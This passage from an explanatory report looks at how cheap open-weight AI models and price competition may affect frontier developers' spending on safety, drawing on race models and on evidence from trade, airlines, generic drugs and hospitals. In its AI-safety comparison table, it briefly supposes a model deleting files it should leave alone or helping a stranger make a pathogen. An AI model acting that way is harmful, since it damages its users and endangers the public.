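R1 was cheap to use, and DeepSeek reported a very low training cost. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Kimi K3 was priced much closer to the best American models, and the heaviest losses fell on Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers with little business besides their models. Taboga argues that open-weight models shift profits within the industry without eliminating them. Companies with other strengths, such as a large customer base or their own cloud services, keep much of what they earn.

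Taboga warns against reading these figures as effects of the releases. Both periods fell in earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider drop in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The futures may also trade too thinly to be reliable. The table doesn't show how a lower price floor affects OpenAI or Anthropic, because it has no figures for either company in 2025, when the cheap model, R1, was released. It has figures for both companies for K3, but that release did not lower the floor.

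Later funding rounds are better evidence of R1's effect. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in March 2025, two months after the release, to $852 billion a year later. The fall in Zhipu's shares points to a more serious problem for mid-tier developers. After a 35 percent drop, a company has to sell 54 percent more shares to raise the same amount. A smaller developer also cannot fund its models and their safety from other businesses, as Alibaba can.

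### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A sale like this makes a developer less dependent on its margins for a while, because shareholders who want their money back have to sell their shares to someone else and cannot withdraw it from the company. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027 and has to persuade private investors again at each funding round.

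New shareholders also have little direct power over Anthropic. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

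Shareholders can still pressure a company through its share price, which affects the cost of raising more money and the value of employees' shares. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that the listing would force Anthropic to choose between developing new technology at a loss and delivering results to investors. Forrester expected the company to favor cutting the running costs of Claude Code over making it more capable. This pressure could reduce safety research, but it could also slow the development of more capable models, which is what makes that research urgent.

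Shareholders have reasons to want some kinds of safety. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says a failure could hurt them through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for writing at length about dangers to investors and saying little about dangers to everyone else. Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic also plays down how much it would pay for safety. If so, the company may have expected investors to dislike such spending.

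### Why time can run out before money does

A cheap rival can reduce a developer's monthly earnings or shorten the period in which it earns them, and these affect the decision to delay a release differently. Suppose a new model cost $1 billion to train and will earn $200 million a month above running costs until rivals match it, 12 months from now. The developer is considering delaying the model's release by two months for more safety testing.

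| Case | Monthly earnings | Lead | Profit if released now | Profit after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rival | $200 million | 12 months | $1.4 billion | $1 billion |
| A rival halves earnings | $100 million | 12 months | $200 million | $0 |
| A rival halves the lead | $200 million | 6 months | $200 million | −$200 million |

Lower earnings reduce the cost of the delay from $400 million to $200 million, but they also leave the developer less profit to pay for it. A shorter lead leaves the developer with the same reduced profit, but the delay still costs $400 million. A rival that catches up quickly is therefore worse for the time available for safety than one that only holds down the price.

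In a 2016 paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied an extreme case in which teams race to build the first transformative AI and only the winner counts. Each team has some ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and each thinks a victory for the other would be as bad as a disaster. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because if it were any more cautious, the other team could overtake it by being less careful. The chance of disaster is 60 percent with a lead of 0.4 and 90 percent with a lead of 0.1. If each team thinks a victory for the other would be only half as bad as a disaster, the leader can choose twice as much safety for the same lead.

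In such a race, a commodity model that is far behind the best model may reduce the leader's revenue, but it doesn't reduce the time the leader has for safety work. It starts to affect that time when distillation or its developer's own research brings it close to the best model.

### What cheaper computing does to a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, and any developer can cause a disaster that hurts them all. Two equations describe what the computing buys:

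performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (computing for safety)^α / performance^θ

The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety, respectively, improve with more computing, while θ measures how much harder a better model is to make safe. A and B are constants. If a developer doubles all its computing, the extra safety work multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^α, but the better model divides them by 2^(θβ). When developers are identical, more expensive computing therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θβ is greater than α, meaning that better performance adds danger faster than safety work reduces it. One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the abstract and equations support it.

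For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and two developers each start with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster (a 90 percent chance). The price of computing then falls by three quarters. Both developers spend as much as before and divide it the same way, so each has four times as much computing as before.

| θ | Each developer's odds | Each avoids a disaster | Both avoid one |
|---|---|---|---|
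| 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% | 86% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 67% |

With θ at 2, each developer does four times as much safety work, but the world is still less safe. The developers would probably shift some computing from performance to safety as the danger grew. This would reduce the loss of safety, but would not reverse it in the calculations by Jensen and colleagues.

Cheaper computing also lowers the price floor, so a lower price floor can accompany either more safety or less. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study in which models became helpful and harmless at similar rates as they grew, but giving harmless answers in a chat is much easier than avoiding a disaster. They also checked their claims numerically at many points but did not prove them in general, and developers in their model can never drop out.

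Their results also suggest that giving careful developers more money doesn't always make everyone safer. When one developer is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival, subsidizing it often makes a disaster more likely, because the rival may neglect safety to keep up. A very large subsidy works better because it puts one developer so far ahead that it no longer has to worry about the race and can spend its cheap computing on safety.

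### Could lower profits slow the race?

If competition for a huge prize leads developers to neglect safety, a smaller prize might make them more careful. ChinaTechNews' *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) argues that cheap Chinese models could make the rewards of the AI race far smaller than investors had assumed.

In the race model, a smaller prize clearly improves safety only where performance creates danger faster than safety work removes it. Jensen and colleagues measure every cost relative to the prize, so halving the prize has the same effect as doubling both the price of computing and the cost of a disaster. Developers then buy roughly half as much computing. With θ at 2, this change alone raises each developer's odds of avoiding disaster from 9 to 1 to nearly 13 to 1. Developers also take more care, because a disaster now costs more relative to the prize. With θ at 0.5,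 buying less computing lowers the odds to about 7.6 to 1, and the extra care may or may not make up for it.

Some developers may also keep racing for other reasons. bturtel argues in *Flooding the AI Frontier* that Chinese labs depend less than American labs on expected profits to raise money. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company plans to use AI to improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors are also still interested in the potential profits, since they valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion four months after the release of Kimi K3. Cheap models would have to lower profit expectations much further before this effect could improve safety much.

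### Is a market with few developers safer?

If close races are dangerous, it may be better to have only one or two leading developers. Vipra and Korinek (2023) give arguments for and against such concentration in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. The arguments in favor are that competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research and release models before society has prepared for them, while a single responsible developer could take more time. Regulators would also find a few companies easier to watch than many.

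But a dominant developer also earns more, and may spend the money on building powerful models faster or lobbying against strict rules. It may be able to corner the supply of chips and skilled staff. Its customers have nowhere else to go, so it has less reason to improve quality. If much of the economy depends on one model, a single fault can cause damage in many places at once. Vipra and Korinek conclude that governments should keep the market open to new competitors and also hold the leading developers to high safety standards, much as they regulate public utilities.

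The case for having fewer AI developers is strongest for dangers that customers neither see nor suffer from. Competition does little to discourage these dangers, so reducing it does little harm and may give developers more time. The case is weaker for faults that customers notice, because competition keeps sellers careful about them, as Hörner found. Even for hidden dangers, the argument depends on the leading developer wanting to use its extra time for safety. Vipra and Korinek doubt that developers' stated concern for safety can always withstand the profit motive.

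If cheap commodity models stayed well behind the leader, they could in principle provide some competition for everyday work and still leave some time for caution at the frontier. The 2026 market looks different, because Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model ability when it appeared in July, and its developer planned to publish the weights.

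## What did cheap rivals do to quality in markets where buyers could see it?

In theory, a cheap rival discourages sellers in the middle of a market long before it affects the best ones. Economists have tested similar predictions in trade, supermarkets and airlines. Exporters with the best products mostly improved them or gained sales, while weaker exporters caught up more slowly or cut their prices. Results in service businesses were mixed. Supermarkets that faced Walmart kept their shelves better stocked, but airlines that faced Southwest had later flights. The effect on quality may depend on whether the newcomer makes customers easier to lose or makes each customer less profitable.

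### Import competition and distance from the best

The broadest evidence comes from *Import Competition and Quality Upgrading* (Amiti and Khandelwal, 2013), which covers exports to the United States from 56 countries in 10,000 products between 1990 and 2005. The paper tests whether producers improve quality faster when they face more foreign competition at home, measured by their own country's import tariffs. It compares each country's tariff on a product with the change in the quality of its exports of that product over the next five years.

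Amiti and Khandelwal inferred quality from prices and sales because nobody records it for thousands of products. If two countries' products cost the same, their method rates the better seller higher. In 2005, for example, the average import price of one type of women's trousers was $140 from India and $163 from Venezuela. India sold over a million more units, so the method rates Indian trousers higher despite their lower price.

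They then expressed the quality of each product as a fraction of the best version any country sold. In the 29 countries where the World Bank's figures suggested it was easier to do business, a tariff cut of 10 percentage points changed quality five years later by about

10 × (0.907 × fraction of the best quality − 0.524) percent

| Fraction of the best quality | Effect of the tariff cut |
|---|---|
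| Near 0 | −5.2% |
| 0.25 | −3.0% |
| 0.5 | −0.7% |
| 0.75 | +1.6% |
| 1 | +3.8% |

The effect changes from negative to positive at 0.58. Products far behind were generally improving faster than the best ones, so the negative figures mostly mean that these products caught up more slowly. The effects are modest. Quality near the top rose by an average of 13 percent over five years, and a tariff cut of this size would account for about 3 percentage points of that.

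The losses far from the top fit the worked example in which the middle-tier developer gave up first. The gains near the top go further than that example, where a cheap rival left the best quality unchanged. One possible reason is that lower tariffs let in excellent imports as well as cheap ones. The best domestic producers may have been trying to get ahead of equally good rivals, as Aghion and co-authors described, rather than responding to a price floor.

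The end of textile quotas is a test closer to the AI case. The United States limited clothing and textile imports from developing countries until 2005. When the quotas ended, China's exports of the most restricted products rose by more than 450 percent. Amiti and Khandelwal found that between 2000 and 2005, other countries' exporters that were far behind in the quality of those products still improved faster than the leaders, but they caught up more slowly than in products where the quotas had not held China back. They found no such difference in the 1990s. Their comparison doesn't show whether the gap closed more slowly because the leaders sped up or because the others slowed down.

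The study's main weakness is that it infers quality from sales at a given price, which a famous brand or a good distributor also raises. The pattern was similar when the researchers used prices alone, but brands and distributors affect prices too. In countries where it was harder to do business, tariffs had little effect on quality, perhaps because other barriers still protected local firms.

### Did anyone make a better product?

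An industry's average quality can rise even if no firm improves its products. Suppose two exporters sell equal amounts, one at quality 1 and the other at quality 2. If cheap competition cuts the lower-quality exporter's share of their combined sales to 30 percent, average quality rises 13 percent, from 1.5 to 1.7.

Martin and Mejean (2014), in *Low-wage country competition and the quality content of high-wage country exports*, used firm-level data to measure this kind of shift among French exporters. They found that the shift raised the average quality of French exports by 10 to 15 percent between 1995 and 2005, with larger increases in markets where competition from low-wage countries had grown more. Competition from other rich countries had the opposite effect, because it put more pressure on the exporters with the best products.

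This result shows who lost sales, not who invested in quality. It also leaves out customers who switched to the cheap imports, and the average quality of what they bought may have fallen. Similarly, if cheap AI models took customers mainly from careless mid-tier developers, the average safety of what established developers sold would rise, even if the customers who left were now using less safe models.

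Better evidence that firms change what they make comes from Peru, where clothing firms faced much stronger competition after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *Import Competition, Quality Upgrading, and Exporting* (Medina, 2024) found that Peruvian firms responded by making more high-quality clothing for rich countries. Profits had fallen on their cheaper lines, so they moved resources that were useful only for making clothes from those lines to the high-quality ones.

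Under this explanation, firms may switch to better clothes even if those clothes become no more profitable. Suppose each of a firm's trained workers brings in $10 a day making basic shirts or $9 making fine ones, so the firm makes basic shirts. If Chinese competition cuts the $10 to $6, the firm does better by moving its workers to fine shirts, which still bring in only $9. In an earlier version of the study, Medina calculated that being able to switch products this way raised the industry's yearly sales by as much as 17.5 percent.

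Castellares (2015) studied the same Peruvian industry and found that more productive firms raised their quality, while less productive firms that could not raise theirs cut prices instead. Average quality still rose between 2001 and 2007. Both studies cover a single industry in one country, so they cannot show how often firms respond this way.

An AI developer can also move scarce resources, mainly researchers and chips, between models. If small models stop earning money, it has a reason to shift both to its best models. Safety would benefit only if premium customers paid for safety improvements, since the same researchers could make the model better at programming instead.

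### Supermarkets that faced Walmart

Supermarkets compete partly on whether customers can find what they came for. In *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, Matsa (2011) used the records used to compile the US consumer price index to track how often products were out of stock. Stores with more competition ran out less often, and competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large chains by about a third. Matsa concluded that the risk of customers switching stores gives supermarkets a strong reason to invest in quality.

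Established chains improved their service when a cheaper rival arrived. But the study covers only one kind of quality, whether shelves are stocked, which is unusually visible because shoppers notice an empty shelf immediately. A store could keep its shelves full while cutting spending on something customers are less likely to notice.

Supermarkets do not seem to have cut prices when Walmart opened nearby. *The Competitive Effects of Entry* combined weekly grocery purchases with the locations and opening dates of Walmart stores over 11 years. When a Walmart Supercenter opened within a mile of a supermarket, the supermarket's revenue fell by 16 percent, but its prices did not change as a result. An established chain may therefore have earned about as much per sale as before, with more reason to worry about losing customers.

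A supermarket that needs cash may still cut quality. Matsa's companion study, *Running on Empty?* (2011), found that chains with heavy debts let more products run out. They seemed to be saving cash for debt payments, even though stores can lose immediate sales and loyal customers through shortages. AI developers with large fixed payments for computing capacity could face the same temptation if cheap rivals reduced their revenue.

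### Airlines that faced Southwest

*Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?* (Prince and Simon, 2015) found that established airlines became less punctual when Southwest Airlines entered their markets. Southwest was both cheap and punctual, so running on time might have helped them keep their passengers. Mother Jones' *Chart of the Day* (2013) reported that the share of their flights more than 15 minutes late rose from 18 percent to about 21 percent, and that average travel time eventually increased by two minutes. According to Dawn (2014), late arrivals rose by 3.2 percentage points within a year of Southwest's entry.

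Prince and Simon suggest two explanations. The airlines may have cut costs to compete with Southwest on price, or they may have avoided matching its punctuality to escape a price war, as sellers do in Shaked and Sutton's model. In an earlier version of their paper, Prince and Simon favored the second explanation because airlines hardly responded when a competitor with only average punctuality entered. In the published version, they called the evidence from other airlines inconclusive. They found that punctuality declined only after the low-cost airlines Southwest, JetBlue and AirTran entered or threatened to enter.

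The timing fits the first explanation fairly well. *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2005) found that established airlines cut fares significantly once Southwest seemed likely to enter a route. Over half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it started flying there. But punctuality began to worsen before Southwest became an obvious threat. The airlines may have anticipated its entry, or Southwest may have chosen growing routes where delays were already getting worse.

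Results differ for other measures of quality. Rupp and Liu (2018), in *Product Quality Choices and Competition*, studied features that passengers can check before buying a ticket. Using schedules from 1998 to 2013, they compared how many seats six large airlines fitted into the same type of aircraft on different routes. Where Southwest also flew, most of these airlines had 1.7 to 4 percent fewer seats per plane, which gave passengers more room. American Airlines had the largest difference, about six fewer seats on a typical jet. These airlines also gave a larger share of seats to first and business class where Southwest flew.

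These figures partly reflect fixed differences between routes. Most of the effects shrank by about half when Rupp and Liu controlled for them. The results also varied by airline. Northwest fitted more seats into its planes on routes where it competed with Sun Country, a smaller low-cost airline.

Kim, Liu and Rupp (2022) found in *When Do Firms Offer Higher Product Quality?* that Wi-Fi, entertainment and power outlets were generally better on more competitive routes but worse where Southwest flew. Travelers can often check these amenities before they book, so the finding doesn't fit a pattern in which airlines improved what passengers could see in advance and cut what they discovered later.

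Low-cost competition does not always hurt punctuality either. In *Low Fares Done Right?*, Khanna studied nearly 500 routes that Frontier Airlines entered after it became an ultra-low-cost airline in 2014. Established airlines cut average fares by 7.2 percent and ran 10.1 percent more flights, while their reliability hardly changed. The added flights gave passengers more choice of departure times, so one kind of quality improved as fares fell. Khanna suggests the airlines added flights to carry the extra passengers that lower fares attracted.

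### Why branded drugs can cost more after generics arrive

When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell generics, which are cheap copies with the same active ingredient. *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals* (Frank and Salkever, 1997) studied 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the early to mid-1980s. The prices of generics fell sharply as more companies sold them, but the prices of the original brands rose.

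The usual explanation is that some buyers care much more about price than others. Suppose a drug costs $2 to make. Of its 100 buyers, 60 will pay up to $10 and 40 loyal ones will pay up to $12. Without generics, the company charges $10, sells to everybody and makes $800. At $12, it would sell only to the loyal buyers and make $400. Then a generic arrives at $3, and the 60 price-sensitive buyers switch. The company no longer has a reason to keep its price at $10, so it raises it to $12 and makes $400, half its earlier profit.

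This effect is not universal, and it may have weakened over time. *The 'Generic Competition Paradox' Revisited* (Saha and Xu, 2021) examined 78 branded drugs between 2009 and 2020. After adjusting for the general rise in prescription drug prices, it found that brand prices rose 6.0 percent a year before generics arrived and fell 1.3 percent a year afterward. The study used list prices, which leave out manufacturers' discounts, so the prices buyers paid may have moved differently.

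Saha and Xu think the market changed because insurers and the firms that manage drug benefits now push patients toward generics. Most states also require pharmacists to supply the generic unless the doctor forbids it. In the example, such rules would make some of the 40 loyal buyers switch too, and the company might have to lower its price to keep the rest. Premium AI developers could similarly lose pricing power if customers let software choose the cheapest adequate model.

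For 45 of the 78 brands, the company had also authorized a generic version of the drug, and the prices of those brands rose faster. A company that earns money from both versions has less reason to keep the brand's price low. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position, since they sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones.

These studies measure prices, so they cannot show what happened to quality. The brand in the example raises its price without changing the drug. Similarly, a high price for a premium AI model would not prove that its developer was spending more on safety. The price could be high just because the most price-sensitive customers had left.

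However, generics can affect investment in better treatments. Grabowski, Lewis and colleagues (2012) argue in *Does Generic Entry Always Increase Consumer Welfare?* that generics change how companies compete in research and promotion, and that in some situations this could leave consumers worse off overall. One problem they consider is free riding. If a company paid for a trial that found a new use for an old drug, for example, every maker of the generic could benefit. AI developers face the same problem when they publish safety methods that cheap rivals can copy.

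### When sellers improve quality and when they cut it

A simple calculation can explain why supermarkets and airlines might respond differently to a cheap rival. Suppose a seller earns a margin of m on each customer before paying for some feature, and the feature costs k per customer. If a share x of customers would leave without it, keeping the feature pays when

x × m > k

A cheap rival gives customers somewhere else to go, which raises x, but it may also force the seller to lower its price, which reduces m.

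In an illustrative example, a supermarket earns $5 per visit and spends 12 cents per visit keeping its shelves full. If only 2 percent of customers would leave over empty shelves, full shelves are worth 10 cents per visit, so the store lets products run out. After Walmart opens nearby, 6 percent would leave. The store has not cut its prices and still earns $5 per visit, so full shelves are now worth 30 cents and the store keeps them stocked.

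Suppose an airline earns $40 per passenger and 1 percent of passengers would leave over delays. Punctuality is then worth 40 cents per passenger, more than the 30 cents it costs. If competition from Southwest cuts the margin to $20, punctuality is worth only 20 cents, and the airline lets its flights run late. But if Southwest also makes passengers twice as likely to leave over delays, punctuality is worth 40 cents again and the airline stays on time. Lower margins therefore explain the delays only if few passengers choose an airline for its punctuality, which none of these studies measured directly.

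In the trade studies, sellers also had to be able to afford the improvement. Peru's less productive firms cut prices because they could not raise their quality, and exporters far behind the best had less to gain from trying. This is a reason to expect mid-tier AI developers to invest less in expensive safety research. But even a developer with a small margin can pay for cheap safeguards if enough customers would leave without them.

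AI safety resembles the features in these studies only in part.

| Feature | When the buyer finds out | Closest counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Legroom | Before buying | Published rules on how long a developer keeps customers' data |
| Stocked shelves | During the visit | Whether a model deletes files it should leave alone |
| Punctuality | After the flight | Mistakes that appear once the work is finished |
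| None in these studies | Perhaps never | Whether a model would help a stranger make a pathogen |

Legroom, full shelves and punctuality all affect the paying customer. Similarly, a customer whose files are deleted by a model bears the loss and can leave. Leading developers therefore have good reason to prevent such faults when cheap rivals appear, as long as their margins hold up.

Few customers would leave because a model helped a stranger make a pathogen. The share x is then close to zero, so a safeguard against such help earns almost nothing whether the margin is $5 or $500. The nearest parallels are risks that buyers cannot judge, such as poor aircraft maintenance or a contaminated drug.

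## What did low prices do to safety in markets where buyers could not see it?

Low prices damaged safety most clearly in generic injectable drugs. Hospitals bought the cheapest version, could not see how carefully each factory was run, and bore few of the consequences when patients came to harm. In England, hospitals with more rivals had more heart-attack deaths when they competed on price, but fewer after the government fixed prices. Competition also led vehicle inspectors, and possibly credit rating agencies, to lower their standards, but in their case the reason was that paying customers wanted lenient results. Flying kept getting safer after fares fell, although less profitable airlines had more accidents.

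### How cheap injectable drugs became unreliable

Nearly every hospital patient in the United States receives a generic sterile injectable, such as saline, morphine or a cancer drug. Every company's version must meet the same standards as the original brand, so hospitals treat them as interchangeable. But Ball (2025), who studies drug manufacturing at Indiana University, notes that two companies can make the same drug in completely different ways. One may use well-trained staff and good equipment, while the other saves money on both.

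These differences matter more for an injection than for a pill, because an injected drug bypasses the digestive system, which usually destroys harmful microbes. Testing samples from a batch does not reliably find contamination, so patients depend on how the factory operates from day to day. Buyers know very little about that. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories, but it treats the link between a drug and its factory as a trade secret and removes product names from the inspection reports it publishes (Wosińska and Frank, 2023, *Federal Policies to Address Persistent Generic Drug Shortages*). Customers of companies that host open-weight AI models similarly cannot easily tell which hosts watch for misuse.

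A hospital often receives one payment for a patient's whole treatment, so it keeps whatever it saves by buying a cheaper version of a drug. Wosińska (2025) reports that three purchasing groups negotiate for hospitals with over 80 percent of American hospital beds. Eight of the 20 most commonly used generic injectables had list prices below $1.

At such prices, a manufacturer earns little extra by running a better factory. One production line may make 20 or 30 products in a year, and workers have to clean it between products. Poor cleaning can leave traces of the previous drug, and repairs to old machines can let in microbes or bits of metal. Manufacturers save money by delaying new equipment, employing fewer quality staff and doing fewer audits. Wosińska notes that when a drug has a low margin, managers have a strong incentive to release a doubtful batch rather than throw it away. Buyers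 usually learn of these problems only after an inspection or a recall. The factory may then have to stop production, which can remove much of the country's supply because only a few production lines make each drug.

Woodcock and Wosińska, who both worked at the FDA, set out this explanation in 2013. In 2011, 251 drugs had run short, nearly three quarters of them sterile injectables. GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs* (2013) cites evidence from their paper that generic manufacturers spent little on reliability. Of 900 applications for generic injectables that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2011, only 11 included a backup factory, compared with almost 20 percent of those for brand-name injectables. A brand-name company loses a large margin on every dose it fails to deliver, so a second factory is worth more to it. Woodcock and Wosińska limited their conclusions to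 injectables because companies that make pills can increase production more easily when a rival stops.

### Did low prices cause the failures?

The FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019) examined 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. For 62 percent of them, the shortage followed manufacturing or quality problems. For 86 of the 163, revenue had been falling by 12.9 percent a year before the shortage and prices by 2.5 percent. For similar drugs that did not run short, revenue fell by 3.3 percent a year and prices rose by 2.9 percent. This contrast may be exaggerated, because the FDA seems to have selected the 86 for their falling revenues and prices. The other 77 showed no such decline, so poor financial incentives could explain about half of these shortages, but probably not all of them.

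In most markets, a shortage raises the price until it becomes worthwhile to produce more. That rarely happened with these drugs. Only 18 percent had a price increase of at least 50 percent that lasted six months.

Better evidence about cause comes from a change in how Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, paid doctors for injectable drugs. *The Role of Government Reimbursement in Drug Shortages* (Yurukoglu, Liebman and Ridley, 2012) studied what happened after the change. Medicare had based payments on published list prices, which could be far above what doctors paid. One cancer drug had a list price of $740 and sold to doctors for $7.50. From 2005, Medicare instead paid 6 percent more than the average price that manufacturers actually received. A doctor who bought a version costing 7 percent more than average now lost money on it, so manufacturers had less room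 to charge more than their rivals.

The median payment for generic injectables fell by about half. Shortages then increased most for drugs with a high share of Medicare patients, and for drugs whose payments or manufacturers' prices had fallen most. Yurukoglu and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent cut in payments added 2.8 days of shortage a year, compared with an average of 60. If the effect is proportional, halving the payment would add about 14 days. Congress changed the rules for reasons other than the condition of particular factories, so there is less risk of confusing cause and effect here than in the FDA's comparison. But the evidence does not separate the extra shortages caused by poor quality from those caused by manufacturers keeping too little spare capacity or choosing not to launch a product.

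Hospitals had little reason to pay more for reliability because patients bore most of the harm. Wosińska and Frank cite an unpublished FDA analysis that put the cost of deaths from one 2011 shortage of a drug for dangerously low blood pressure at $13.7 billion, or more than $2 million per hospital. The extra staff work caused by all drug shortages costs the average hospital only about $66,000 a year. Even a hospital that knew exactly which factory was safest would save too little to justify paying more than a small part of what that safety was worth to patients.

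The FDA cannot easily make up for these weak incentives by enforcing its standards strictly, because some products come largely from one factory. Single factories have supplied 60 percent of the country's one-liter saline bags and half of its injectable morphine. Closing such a factory could harm more patients than the fault inspectors found there, so the FDA often lets production continue while the company fixes the problem. Wosińska calls these factories "too important to fail" and argues that this leniency weakens the threat of punishment. The market has not corrected itself either. *The Hollowing Out of America's Medicine Cabinet*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for more manufacturing in the United States, counted 223 active drug shortages on March 31, 2026.

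### Did patients receive worse drugs?

Shortages show that factories failed, but not whether patients had already received unsafe drugs. Ball and co-authors compared reports of serious adverse events, which include hospitalization, disability and death, for generics made in different countries. They matched drugs by active ingredient, form and method of use, and did not limit the comparison to injectables. The study included 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93 percent of them from India, and 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. ScienceAlert reported that drugs made in India had 54 percent more serious adverse events than those made in the United States.

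Older generics accounted for this result, according to the Kelley School of Business. Ball argues that prices and margins fall as a generic ages, which gives manufacturers more reason to cut corners. But reports of adverse events don't prove that a drug caused them, and factories in the two countries differ in more than their margins. The FDA has usually inspected American factories with little or no notice but given Indian ones weeks or months to prepare. When it tried unannounced inspections in India, the odds that a factory would receive the worst rating rose by nearly 250 percent. A factory with a 10 percent chance of that rating in an announced inspection would have about a 28 percent chance in an unannounced one. Weaker inspection in India may therefore explain part of the difference in adverse events.

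Another study, by Ball, Shah and Wowak, links safety to competition more directly. It examined 939 recalls by 64 companies between 2002 and 2014, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018). Companies whose drugs faced more competition recalled more products for serious faults but fewer for minor ones, such as small labeling mistakes, where managers have more freedom to decide whether a recall is needed. The researchers suspect that competition led companies to relax their standards and to report fewer of the problems they could keep quiet about. If so, safety records may be least reliable where price competition is strongest.

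Better information might not be enough to solve the problem. In experiments with thousands of consumers and pharmacists, Ball and co-authors found that people preferred a drug from India or China with a five-star quality rating to an American or Canadian one with three stars. Wosińska objects that a pharmacy receives the same payment for every version of a drug, so it has no reason to stock a better one, and the patient can only take what the pharmacy has or go without.

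### Two experiments with competition between English hospitals

England's National Health Service has introduced competition between hospitals twice. In the 1990s, local public agencies bought care for their residents and negotiated prices with hospitals. Under the 2006 reform, patients could choose among five hospitals, and the government set the price of each treatment.

Researchers judged both reforms by deaths after heart attacks. Ambulances usually take these patients to a nearby hospital, so a hospital can't easily improve its figures by attracting healthier people.

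For the first reform, *Competition and quality*, by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, found that hospitals with more competition had higher death rates but shorter waiting times. According to the 2003 version of the paper, they measured competition by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive and followed death rates from 1991 to 1999. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it, so the researchers could check whether the gap between competitive areas and others changed with the policy. The agencies could see waiting times but could not compare death rates, because nobody published these for individual hospitals until 1999. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had cut quality that buyers could not see in order to shorten waiting times. An earlier study that compared hospitals using data from 1995 to 1998 had found only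 a small effect on deaths.

The second reform had the opposite result. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper used records from 162 hospitals, with about 68,000 discharges each per year, to compare how outcomes changed after the reform where patients had several hospitals within reach and where they had few. Where competition was more feasible, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives* (2011) also found that heart-attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas after 2006.

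These two reforms are the closest thing to a test of price competition itself, because hospitals could win contracts by charging less in the first but not in the second. Both took place in the same health system, and researchers used the same measure of quality and similar measures of competition.

The calculation used earlier for supermarkets and airlines shows why this could matter. Suppose a hospital earns £200 per patient before paying for extra nurses, who cost £6 per patient, and would lose 4 percent of its patients without them. The nurses are worth £8 per patient, so the hospital employs them. If competition forces it to accept £100 per patient, and buyers still can't see what the nurses do, the nurses are worth only £4 and the hospital stops employing them. If the price is instead fixed, so that the hospital still earns £200, and a new rival means it would lose 8 percent of its patients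 without the nurses, they are worth £16 and it has reason to employ more.

The comparison is imperfect because the reforms differed in more than the price rule. In the second reform, patients also received information about hospital quality and chose the hospital themselves. The reforms took place a decade apart, with different levels of health spending. Pollock and co-authors also objected in 2011 that heart-attack patients rarely choose a hospital, so choice could not have saved them. The usual reply is that hospitals competing for other patients improve their management, which helps everyone they treat. Bloom and co-authors later supported this by finding that English hospitals with more rivals were better managed.

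American evidence also fits the distinction between fixed and negotiated prices, though less neatly. Medicare pays hospitals fixed prices, and Kessler and McClellan found that competition reduced deaths among its heart-attack patients in the 1990s, but its effect in the 1980s was unclear.

The AI market is closer to the first English reform, since developers are free to undercut each other and customers seldom see rare failures.

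### When customers want a lenient inspector

Competition can undermine safety even when prices are capped. New York State lets private garages test vehicles' exhaust and limits what they can charge. A 2013 study by Bennett and co-authors of 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. Earlier research by Hubbard in California found that drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

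Patients want good care from a hospital, but drivers mostly want their car to pass its test, because failing means paying for a repair that mainly benefits other people. Competition helps drivers find a garage that will pass the car.

A higher price would encourage garages to be honest only if officials caught enough lenient ones. A garage that earns more from each driver loses more when one leaves after a failed test, but it also loses more if the state takes away its license. By contrast, a drug manufacturer with a larger margin has more reason to prevent faults that would stop its sales.

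Credit ratings involve a similar conflict. A company that borrows by selling bonds pays an agency to rate them, and investors use the rating to judge how likely the company is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business. Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries where a third agency, Fitch, had a larger or smaller market share during the years it became a serious competitor. As Fitch's share grew, the other two agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting which companies would default.

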